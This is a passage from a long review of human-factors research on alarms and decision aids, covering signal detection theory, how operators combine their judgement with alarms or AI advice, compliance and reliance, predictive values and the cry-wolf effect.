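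Combining an alarm with an operator improves detection most when the two are about equally good. By Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, an alarm and an operator who each have a d' of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm's d' is 2 and the operator's is 1, they can reach at most about 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing.

The best threshold for the alarm changes even with a perfect operator. In the worked example, if only the pair's final decisions incur costs and the operator's d' is also 2, the best threshold rises from 0.19 to about 0.7. But the expected cost falls by only 5%, from about 4,020 to 3,820. The much larger loss in the nurse's case came from her limited time, which suggests that workload is the main reason to follow Sorkin and Woods's advice.

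All these figures assume that, given the true state of the world, the alarm and the operator err independently. A nurse who checks an asystole alarm by looking at the ECG trace sees the same flat line that set it off, so a loose electrode can mislead both. If her evidence were the same as the alarm's, the alarm would add no information and she should not move her threshold. Feeling for a pulse gives her separate evidence. Meyer and Kuchar expect operators and alarms to share information often, so real benefits will usually be smaller than the formula predicts.

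### How far people fall short

People usually move their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta" and first observed it in unaided detection, in how people responded to base rates and payoffs. Meyer and Kuchar found the same pattern in studies of aided detection. In one, from 1974, participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. Most gave the cue too little weight. When the cue was highly valid, however, they seemed to listen less carefully, even though the sound was still a more reliable guide than the cue. In later simulations of a production line, participants kept responding to warning lights that were unrelated to the machine's state.

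Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall in three experiments with 113 participants. Participants saw images of random blue and orange dots, on average 52% one colour and 48% the other, and decided which colour was dominant. They judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d' of 3 and was right 93% of the time. They knew the 93% figure, and they learned after every image whether they had been correct.

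The aid raised hit rates from about 82% to 90%, lowered false-alarm rates from about 14% to 9%, and raised d' by 0.54 on average. But the aid alone had a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, so the average participant would have done better by copying its answer every time.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with the d' that seven rules for combining the two judgements would have produced.

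| Rule | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
|---|---|
| Weight the aid's and the person's evidence by their sensitivities | +1.00 |
| Weight the two equally | +0.92 |
| Move the threshold by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Answer yes if either the person or the aid does | +0.46 |
| Let the more sensitive of the two decide | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
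| In a disagreement, toss a coin | −0.27 |

The participants outperformed only the coin toss. On average, they moved their thresholds 0.54 to 0.60 standard deviations from the neutral point, about half the ideal 1.19. Two of the experiments also showed participants how strong the aid's evidence was, but neither this nor a points system that rewarded correct answers produced a measurable benefit. A conference summary, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, adds that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than individuals combined theirs with an aid's.

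One possible explanation is that people move their threshold too little. Another is that they defer to the aid on some occasions and ignore it on others. Someone who shifts a threshold will override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random is as likely to override it when the evidence is weak. Bartlett and McCarley found that the two accounts fitted their data equally well. They preferred the first because the second fitted only if participants had no common tendency to defer at any particular rate. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) then tested both accounts in two experiments with numerical readings, at two levels of difficulty. A mixture in which people switch between the two strategies from one judgement to the next fitted best, so moving the threshold too little is probably only part of the explanation.

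*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), a newer experiment with 127 participants, varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an aid can help most. In the contingent cutoff model, the ideal shift is also larger in these conditions. For a person with a d' of 2, it is 0.83 standard deviations if the aid's d' is also 2, and 1.32 if it is 3. Both figures double for a person who finds the task harder and has a d' of 1. If people shift by roughly the same amount whatever the conditions, they will fall further short as the ideal shift grows, which may explain the result.

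People do adjust to difficulty to some extent. In another recent pair of experiments, reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants who had to categorise shapes sought help more often on difficult items and were more influenced by it. So people seem to rely on the aid more on hard tasks, but still not enough.

### Advice from AI systems

The same weakness appears when the aid is an AI model and the user is a professional. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, in which people looked for skin cancers, bowel lesions, deepfakes and false headlines, among other things. It treated correct advice as the signal. When advice contradicts a person's first judgement, adopting it is a hit if the advice is correct and a false alarm if it is wrong.

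The AI models were right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.4, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad, and they tended to reject both. Always following the AI would have given better results, since it was right in about 62% of disagreements, while the participants' final answers were right in about 52%.

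Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person, who sees neither answer, breaks the tie. In simulations using recorded unaided judgements, this method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the gain may come from the extra human judgement. The second person seems to add little discrimination, though. In the pooled data, tie-breakers were right in about 62% of disagreements, no more often than a rule of always following the AI. The method does leave a person responsible for the final decision.

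In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that participants gave AI advice too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they distrusted the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The contingent cutoff model assumes that the operator's d' stays the same whatever the aid does, but if a confident prediction makes people look less carefully, their own evidence becomes weaker just when they might need it to catch the AI's mistake.

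A designer who knows about these biases can choose the aid's output to account for them. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose dividing an AI model's predictions into a few categories, with boundaries chosen so that people who misjudge probabilities make the best decisions. Like Sorkin and Woods, they set the machine's thresholds for the human and machine as a pair, but they focus mainly on human bias instead of workload.

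### When a poor alarm is worse than none

Trusting a useless alarm can make an operator perform worse than they would without it. Suppose an operator with a d' of 2 works with an alarm that sounds half the time, whether or not there is danger. If the operator treats it as the alarm described earlier, with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, their hit rate falls from 84% to 77% and their false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 23%. Their d' drops to about 1.5. An operator who trusts a poor alarm too little just performs as if alone. But an operator who trusts a very good alarm too little makes the pair perform worse than the alarm could by itself.

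*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion from a simple probability model. Weighing an aid's advice case by case is worthwhile only if the user can recognise when the aid, or their own judgement, is likely to be wrong. A user who can't do this would be better off always accepting the advice or always ignoring it.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) looked for the level of reliability below which imperfect aids stop helping. They gathered 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. These are usually cited as coming from 20 studies, although Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, count 16. Participants could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether performance with the aid was significantly better, significantly worse or neither, and fitted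 a line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below that level, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA with a stricter method. They measured the size of each effect, not just its statistical significance, and dropped studies that lacked a proper baseline. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a similar break-even point, 0.65, but a much wider interval, from 0.39 to 0.72. All the harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group, in which participants were also flying an aircraft or controlling a drone. Without these two studies, there would be no break-even point to estimate. The figure of 0.70 is therefore weak evidence about alarms in general. It fits better with Sorkin and Woods's point about workload, since the people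 harmed by poor aids were the ones with other work to do.

"Reliability" here means the share of occasions on which the alarm is right, counting both hits and correct rejections. One of the two studies included two aids that were each 60% reliable. The first caught every dangerous event but also sounded on 80% of safe occasions, while the second caught only 20% of events but never gave a false alarm. Performance with the first aid was more than two standard deviations worse than with no aid on both measures that Rein and colleagues list. With the second, it was one standard deviation worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. A single reliability figure cannot distinguish between these aids because it counts misses and false alarms equally.

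The figure is even less useful for rare dangers. In the worked example, the alarm with the lowest expected cost is right only 58% of the time. A rule that rejected any alarm below 70% would exclude it but accept one that never sounded, which would have a reliability of 99%.

Reliability also depends on which safe occasions the analyst includes. Rein and colleagues evaluated the FAA's conflict probe, software that predicts losses of separation between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above the upper end of their interval when they credited it for every pair of aircraft that it correctly left alone, but below the lower end when they gave no credit for these pairs. Many of the pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them, so handling them correctly was little evidence of reliability. Rein and colleagues suggested that controllers help decide which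 pairs belong in such a test.

### Why skilled operators get worse alarms

An alarm's predictive value also depends on the operator's skill. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why better operators receive worse warnings*, noticed that in many systems the operator helps determine how often danger occurs, whereas the usual analysis treats that frequency as independent of what the operator does. A skilled operator corrects a drifting temperature before it becomes dangerous. Dangerous states then occur less often, so a larger share of the remaining alarms are false, although the alarm has not changed. Meyer and Bitan demonstrated the effect with a simple model and then in a process control experiment.

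The effect is large with the alarm from the earlier example (H = 0.84, F = 0.16). Suppose a novice lets a process become dangerous on 10% of occasions, and an expert on 1%.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of danger | 10% | 1% |
| Alarms that are true (PPV) | 37% | 5% |
| Silences with nothing wrong (NPV) | 97.9% | 99.8% |

The expert has good reason to respond to the alarm with less urgency, but a manager who compared only response rates might mistake this for complacency. A plant can be misled in the same way if it judges its alarms by PPV, which may fall after a successful training programme because the operators have improved.

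The alarm's best threshold rises too, as it does whenever danger becomes rarer. For a detector with a d' of 2, the best threshold is 1.2 standard deviations higher for the expert than for the novice, so an alarm tuned on novices' records will sound too often for experts.

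## Compliance and reliance

Compliance and reliance are two ways of depending on an alarm. An operator complies by taking the action the alarm signals when it sounds, and relies on it by not checking or acting while it is silent. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply with it by leaving the building when it sounds, and rely on it by staying inside because it is silent. In the contingent cutoff model, compliance corresponds to the lower threshold an operator adopts after an alarm, and reliance to the higher threshold after silence.

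Trust is an attitude that may or may not show in behaviour. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) uses Lee and See's definition of trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

People can change how they use an aid without changing how much they say they trust it, as one of Schuler's experiments shows. Participants played drone operators, using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an aid announced whether four camera images contained a threat. They could accept the aid's answer or switch screens to check it. For one group of 25 people, only 18% of the alarms were true, but 96% of the silences were correct. Their average trust rating was 48 out of 100 in both the first and last quarters of the session. Between those quarters, the share of alarms they acted on without checking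 fell from 26% to 6%, while the share of silences they accepted without checking rose from 47% to 66%. A single trust rating could not measure this change because participants had learned to believe some of the aid's answers and doubt others.

Trust ratings predict behaviour to some extent. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment in which people could accept or reject advice from an automated system, rated trust correlated with compliance at 0.45. Differences in rated trust therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance.

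### What each response should depend on

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested the distinction between compliance and reliance after an experiment in which students ran a simulated production process aided by a warning light. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) analysed how people should respond to warnings and concluded that compliance should depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV.

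The argument follows from the cost rule. For an operator with no other evidence, the probability of danger is PPV after an alarm and 1 − NPV after silence, so the operator should

- comply if PPV > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)
- rely if NPV > C_M / (C_FA + C_M)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should comply with an alarm when PPV is above 20% and rely on its silence when NPV is above 80%. Once the alarm has sounded, NPV no longer matters, even for operators who also have evidence of their own.

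Researchers often shorten this to a rule that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. This rule can mislead because false alarms can also lower NPV. Suppose danger is present on half of all occasions and an alarm catches 80% of dangers. If its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 60%, PPV falls from 89% to 57%, but NPV also falls, from 82% to 67%. The alarm misses as many dangers as before, but it is silent on fewer safe occasions, so misses make up a larger share of the silences. An operator would have good reason to rely on it less. A fair test of Meyer's argument must therefore vary either PPV or NPV while holding the other constant. The problem almost disappears when danger is rare, because NPV stays close to 100% at both false-alarm rates.

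### An experiment with two faulty aids

One way to hold NPV constant is to use an aid that never misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley; technical report 2006, journal article 2007) compared such an aid with one that never gave a false alarm.

The 32 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to track a moving target at the top of the screen, and they watched a gauge below it and pressed a key if its value left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed on every trial, so checking it took some mental arithmetic. Each trial lasted 30 seconds. Half of the 80 scored trials contained a failure, which began 5 to 12 seconds into the trial.

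One group of students had no aid, and the other three heard a synthetic voice whenever their aid detected a failure. The researchers told students with a faulty aid which kind of error to expect. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's response was correct.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's hits / misses | – | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 8 / 32 |
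| Aid's false alarms / correct rejections | – | 0 / 40 | 32 / 8 | 0 / 40 |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Students' d' | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Both faulty aids were right on 60% of trials and had a d' of about 1.4, less than half that of the unaided students. By Meyer and Kuchar's approximation, combining either aid perfectly with a student's own judgement would have raised d' only from 3.03 to about 3.1. Paying attention to the faulty aids could therefore help students only slightly, and it could make their judgements a good deal worse.

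The miss-prone aid affected behaviour as Meyer's argument predicts. When it sounded, students reported the failure in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). When it was silent and nothing was wrong, they agreed with it 82% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid. They also caught 95% of the failures it missed, so they were watching the gauge themselves.

The false-alarm-prone aid reduced compliance, again as predicted. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to its true alarms. They still agreed with 93% of them, which suggests that they checked the gauge before answering. They also agreed with 35% of its false alarms.

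The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it had no reason to watch the gauge during silence. Surprisingly, they still did worse on the tracking task than students with the miss-prone aid, with a mean error of 243 compared with 182 in the seconds before any alarm or failure. The report gives means of 98 for students without an aid and 131 for those with the perfect aid, but it also describes the perfect aid as an improvement, so these two figures are probably swapped. Either way, both are well below the errors with the faulty aids. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance, and that the two responses were not fully independent.

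However, tracking error is only an indirect measure of reliance. A more direct measure is how often students agreed with the aid when it was correctly silent. They agreed with the false-alarm-prone aid 92% of the time, almost the same as with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues also consider a different explanation for the poor tracking. The aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, and 32 of those alarms were false, so students could expect to have to judge an alarm within seconds. It would have made sense to prepare by reading the new safe range in advance, but doing so would have harmed tracking even if they fully trusted the aid's silence. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because these students responded more slowly than the others, though they might have been even slower without the preparation.

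### Do false alarms reduce reliance?

Eye movements measure more directly how much people check. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the gaze of student pilots who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored gauges for system failures. The table shows how much of their time the pilots spent looking at the gauges when workload was low, and how long they took to look at them after an alarm when workload was high. For pilots without an aid, the delay starts at the failure.

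| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before the first look | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The perfect aid more than halved the time that pilots spent watching the gauges, but the false-alarm-prone aid hardly reduced it. The extra checking looks like a loss of reliance caused by false alarms, but some of it was justified because the false-alarm-prone aid also missed one of the ten failures. The effect on compliance, measured by the delay after an alarm, was much larger. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took almost as long to look at the gauges as those with no aid.

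*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports a better-controlled test in which every aid made both kinds of error. Their earlier paper, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), describes the method in full. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images of nine digits. Before each image, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". Half of the images contained the target, and students gained or lost 10 points for each answer.

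In one comparison, PPV stayed at 90% while NPV was either 75% or 95%. In the other, NPV stayed at 90% while PPV was 75% or 95%. The researchers also measured each student's threshold, c, without cues, which gave them a baseline for both responses:

- compliance = c without cues − c after a red cue
- reliance = c after a green cue − c without cues

A value of zero means that the cue did not move the student's threshold at all.

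Students complied to about the same degree whether NPV was 75% or 95%, as they should if Meyer is right. But they relied on green cues when PPV was 95% and not when it was 75%, even though a green cue was right 90% of the time in both groups. The ideal shift after such a cue is about two standard deviations for someone with a d' of about 1, roughly what these students achieved without cues.

Both cues were visible and students received feedback after every image, so the popular explanation for this asymmetry, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, doesn't fit well here. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid makes them take precautions when it is silent. Misses could still have a modest effect on compliance that went undetected, since each comparison involved only 30 students. The effect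 on reliance appeared in students' thresholds and response times but not in their confidence ratings.

Other experiments have found little or no effect of false alarms on reliance. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found that the false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance among 88 participants. In a recent replication with broadly similar results, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 participants an aid for avoiding drone collisions and made its misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Participants complied more with a miss-prone aid and relied more on a false-alarm-prone one. The two errors therefore had different effects, although false alarms could still have reduced reliance less than misses did.

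Misses and false alarms lowered trust to a similar degree in the replication, which is further evidence that trust and behaviour are distinct. According to Yamani, who worked on the experiment, changes in trust helped explain the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. Chancey and colleagues had argued that trust should influence behaviour only when the operator faces some risk and a noticeable choice. An alarm presents that choice more clearly than silence does.

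Schuler's experiment offers another reason to doubt that false alarms generally destroy reliance. Schuler varied the base rate of threats across five groups, so PPV and NPV moved in opposite directions. By the last quarter, the group with a PPV of only 18% and an NPV of 96% accepted 66% of silences without checking, while the group with a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75% accepted 40%. If false alarms were the main influence on reliance, the order should have been reversed. Schuler concludes that participants adapted to PPV and NPV independently. The data fit that conclusion, but the design can't separate the two influences because both values changed at once. Reliance also didn't fall steadily with NPV. It was lowest, at 33%, in the middle group.

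The dissertation also contains a meta-analysis of how dependence varies with reliability. Schuler screened more than 20,000 records published between 1996 and 2021 and found 22 usable studies in which people worked on two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. The outcome was "blind" compliance or reliance, in which the operator accepted the aid's answer without checking it.

| | Blind compliance | Blind reliance |
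|---|---|---|
| Articles (data points) | 12 (93) | 9 (82) |
| Average rate | 44% | 60% |
| Rise per 10-point increase in predictive value | 7.4 points, with PPV | 8.9 points, with NPV |

Both slopes are clearly above zero, and the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.37). People therefore respond to the predictive value that should matter for each behavior, PPV for compliance and NPV for reliance, and by broadly similar amounts. But the analysis can't settle the dispute over independence, because Schuler did not test whether PPV also affected reliance or NPV also affected compliance.

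These experiments support Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance better than they support the claim that the two are fully independent. Compliance seems to depend mainly on PPV and little on misses. Reliance depends on NPV, but a low PPV also reduces it under some conditions that nobody has yet identified.

### Which error does more harm?

Dixon and colleagues also concluded that false alarms damage overall performance more than misses do. Their data support this for the gauge task. Judging from the agreement rates, students with the false-alarm-prone aid missed about 7% of failures and reported a failure on about 30% of safe trials. With the miss-prone aid, the figures were 4% and 18%. Because the miss-prone group did better on both counts, giving misses more weight would not reverse the result. On the tracking task, however, the difference between the two groups was not statistically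 significant. The groups were also very small. One had eight students, and the other had seven after the researchers excluded an outlier.

The larger problem is that misses did less harm in the experiment than they usually would, because students had better reasons to keep looking than most real operators do. Failures occurred on half of the trials, students knew that their aid would miss most of them, and they had only one gauge to watch. If failures occurred on 1% of trials instead, the same two aids would have very different predictive values.

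| Share of trials with a failure | PPV of the false-alarm-prone aid | NPV of the miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 56% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 99.2% |

The miss-prone aid has an NPV of 99.2%, so an operator with no other evidence should rely on its silence unless a miss is more than about 124 times as bad as a false alarm. Four fifths of failures would then go unreported. The false-alarm-prone aid has a PPV of 1.2%, so the operator should ignore its alarms unless a miss is more than about 79 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who ignored them would catch no failures. The laboratory ranking of the two aids is therefore a poor guide to rare dangers, for which both could be nearly useless.

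How noticeable the errors are also matters. A student who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees the mistake immediately, but may not notice a miss until the end of the trial, if at all. Outside the laboratory, an operator may take much longer to learn of a miss. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites an experiment in which misses and false alarms that were equally easy to spot had similar effects on trust, as they did in the replication by Jackson and colleagues. False alarms may often do more damage to trust simply because people notice more of them.

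Sources disagree about whether people mind false alarms or misses more. The train study notes that false alarms have often harmed trust and performance more than misses have, while *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites research suggesting that false alarms typically reduce trust less. The consequences of each error probably explain some of the disagreement. A train that brakes for an object mistaken for a person loses some time, and a pharmacist who rechecks a correctly filled bottle loses a few moments, but a miss in either job could injure someone.

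Schuler also describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in a simulated chemical plant. Lowering PPV from 90% to 70% reduced blind compliance by roughly 25%, and lowering NPV from 98% to 93% reduced blind reliance by the same amount. People were about equally sensitive to proportional increases in both kinds of error, since each became about three times as common. The share of false alarms among alarms rose from 10% to 30%, and the share of misses among silences rose from 2% to 7%. People seem more sensitive to misses when the changes are compared in percentage points, because NPV fell by less than PPV.

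Designers usually adjust an aid's threshold rather than choose between an aid that only misses and one that only gives false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe tested such an adjustment with student pilots, who did a tracking task while an alert helped them spot conflicting aircraft. Lowering the alert's threshold changed its errors from 10 misses and 10 false alarms to 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The share of alerts that were correct (PPV) fell only from 78% to 72%, while the share of non-alerts that were correct (NPV) rose from 71% to 82%. Pilots complied less with the alert, but they detected conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

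The result contradicts any general rule that false alarms are worse than misses. However, the two thresholds came from separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Wickens and Colcombe point out that lowering a threshold reduces misses, so the operator can spend less time checking while the alarm is silent and more on other work, but it also produces more alarms, which interrupt that work. The net effect depends on how long each interruption lasts and how much checking the operator would otherwise do.

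The effect of an imperfect aid also depends on the difficulty of the task and the operator's priorities. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave participants a very difficult search for military targets and varied its priority relative to a second task. An aid that was only 60% reliable improved their performance, whereas equally reliable aids had harmed the performance of the students watching the gauge. People who struggle to detect the signal themselves have more to gain from a poor aid. Changing the priorities had a larger effect when the aid was miss-prone, probably because operators then have to decide how much to search for targets themselves. Directing attention to a false-alarm-prone aid made overall performance worse.

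Losing some reliance can be useful. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* describes a simulator study in which drivers who ignored a collision warning because of its false alarms were less affected when it missed a critical event, presumably because they had kept watching the road. A driver who relied fully on a warning that rarely erred might have been less prepared for the same miss.

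### When one alarm affects the response to another

Meyer's argument also implies that an operator should judge each alarm by its own record. But cockpits and control rooms contain many alarms, and operators may not keep the alarms' records separate. The theory of system-wide trust, which Rice and colleagues tested in 2010, holds that operators treat several aids as one entity, so an unreliable aid reduces trust in the others. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* combined this theory with Meyer's distinction to examine whether one aid's false alarms and misses reduce trust in the other aids in different ways.

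Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, found further evidence for the theory. Participants monitored two drones flying to a destination while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted a perfectly reliable drone less and used it less.

Because of such contagion, the cost of a false alarm, C_FA, used to calculate the best threshold should include any loss of response to other alarms in the same room or cockpit. A manufacturer who tests one device at a time can't observe that loss, so each device's threshold could be the best for that device alone while the devices together produce more false alarms than is best for the operator.

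## What people do when alarms are often false

An unreliable alarm can weaken people's responses to neighbouring alarms, but it weakens their response to that alarm most. The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly to an alarm, or not at all, after many earlier ones have proved false. The name comes from the fable of the shepherd boy, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used it as the title of a 1984 book on false alarms.

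The villagers in the fable may have stayed at home because they had lost trust in the boy, or because they had worked out that there was rarely a wolf and decided that the few real ones weren't worth all the runs up the hill. The second reason is a discount for a low PPV, and it need not involve any ill feeling towards the boy. If people only discount, they should respond in the same way to two alarms with the same PPV and the same stakes, and someone who knows the PPV in advance should discount from the first alarm onwards. If people lose trust, the kind of false alarm they have met may also matter.

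A driving experiment held the PPV constant and varied the kind of false alarm. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) put 64 drivers in a simulator, where each met 17 traffic events. Five would end in a collision unless the driver acted, and the other 12 were harmless, such as a car parking at the roadside. One group's collision warning sounded for all 17 events. Another group's sounded for the five critical events and at 12 random moments. Both warnings were right 29% of the time, but the random alarms reduced trust and compliance, while the alarms for harmless events that drivers could see fostered both.

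Discounting alone would not produce this difference. If anything, the difference should be reversed, because a driver in the random group who heard an alarm and saw something happening ahead could be sure that the event was critical. In the other group, the alarm didn't distinguish critical events from harmless ones. Drivers seem to tolerate a false alarm when they can see what set it off. However, the drivers in this study had only five critical events from which to learn the pattern, and they heard false alarms far more often than drivers on real roads do.

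### All, none or in proportion

An operator who can't tell true alarms from false ones can respond to all of them, none, or some. Researchers call the first two strategies extreme responding. In probability matching, the operator responds to a share of alarms that roughly equals the share that are true (the PPV). If the PPV is 30%, the operator responds to about 30% of alarms.

Some algebra shows what matching costs. If a share q of alarms is true and the operator responds to a share r, chosen without any other evidence, then

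share of alarms handled correctly = r × q + (1 − r) × (1 − q)

This is a straight line in r, so it is highest at either r = 0 or r = 1. If both errors are equally serious, the operator should respond to every alarm when q is above 50% and to none when it is below. Matching sets r equal to q. At a PPV of 25%, matching is correct 62.5% of the time, while ignoring every alarm is correct 75% of the time. If one error is more serious than the other, the operator should switch from none to all at a different value of q. But the line stays straight, so matching is not the best strategy however much more serious one error is. A mixed response makes sense only if the operator has other evidence about which alarms to respond to.

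Two experiments from 1995 found different responses to alarms that are often false. In one, reported in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) paid participants for accuracy on a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. Response times were short when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that were true, was high, and mostly long when it was low. At PPVs in between, response times fell into two clusters, one short and one long. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most responses were prompt at a PPV of 39% or more and slow at 25%. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies to be close to the best possible under the experiment's bonuses and penalties, so it was reasonable for participants to respond slowly when warnings were often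 false.

In the other experiment, by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms to some degree, and only about 10% responded to all alarms or to none. Bliss later reviewed several such experiments and found that this all-or-none responding was rare (0 to 12%) when participants could check an alarm, but rose to as much as 52% when they could not.

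### Responding without a way to check

Manzey and colleagues studied the question in four experiments with 256 participants, over a wider range of PPVs. In the first, 56 students had no way to check whether the alarms were correct. In a simulated chemical plant control room, they did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an automatic inspector judged containers of the finished product. It showed a green light if it judged a container good and a red light if it judged it faulty. The student then had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points, and either kind of error lost two. Each correct order earned 1.5 points, and the points were worth money.

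The inspector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% for every student, which is a d' of 1.09. The researchers varied the PPV by changing only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which gave five groups with PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision. They then saw a table of the inspector's actual hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, so they began the scored blocks knowing how often its alarms were true.

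In the second scored block, students responded to about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, and to almost all alarms at 70% and 90%. At the lower PPVs, individual students differed greatly in how often they responded, although the averages look like probability matching.

| PPV | Students | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Responded to some | Responded to at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
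| 30% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% or 90% | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

At a PPV of 10%, the students responded to an average of 16% of alarms, but their individual rates varied widely. One student responded to every alarm, four responded to about a fifth, and seven responded to almost none, so a manager who saw only the average would have misjudged how individual students behaved.

Across the three lowest PPVs, 16 of the 35 students ignored nearly all alarms. Loss of trust probably doesn't explain this, since the students knew the PPV before they started and the buzzer was off during the scored blocks. They had no new mistakes to learn from, yet their responses became more extreme from one block to the next, as though they were settling on a policy. Groups with a PPV of 50% or less also completed more orders than the other two groups, because ignoring an alarm leaves time for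 other work.

The 19 who didn't ignore the alarms are harder to explain. Those with a mixed strategy responded to 20%, 47% and 66% of alarms at PPVs of 10%, 30% and 50%, mostly more often than strict matching would require. Below a PPV of 50%, each response lowered their expected score. Manzey and colleagues think that such people are reluctant to do nothing while an alarm is on. Meyer had found something similar in the simulated production line, where participants found a worthless warning particularly hard to ignore when the display merged it with the readings they were judging.

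### When ignoring alarms is rational

Ignoring nearly every alarm was the right choice at a PPV of 10% because the two errors cost the same. Rearranging the rule for compliance gives the general condition. Without other evidence, an operator should ignore an alarm only if

C_M / C_FA < (1 − PPV) / PPV

At a PPV of 30%, the right-hand side is about 2.3, and at 10% it is 9. Ignoring alarms that are 90% false is therefore sensible if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, but a serious mistake if it is fifty times as bad. In the worked example with a d' of 2 and a base rate of 1%, the best threshold gives a PPV of 2.2%, so the right-hand side is about 44. A miss in that example is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, so the operator should respond to every alarm.

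An operator can thus know how often the alarm is true and still respond wrongly, by underestimating the harm a miss causes. Telling such an operator that the alarm deserves more trust won't help. Explaining the harm might, although it may fall on someone else while the operator deals with the interruptions.

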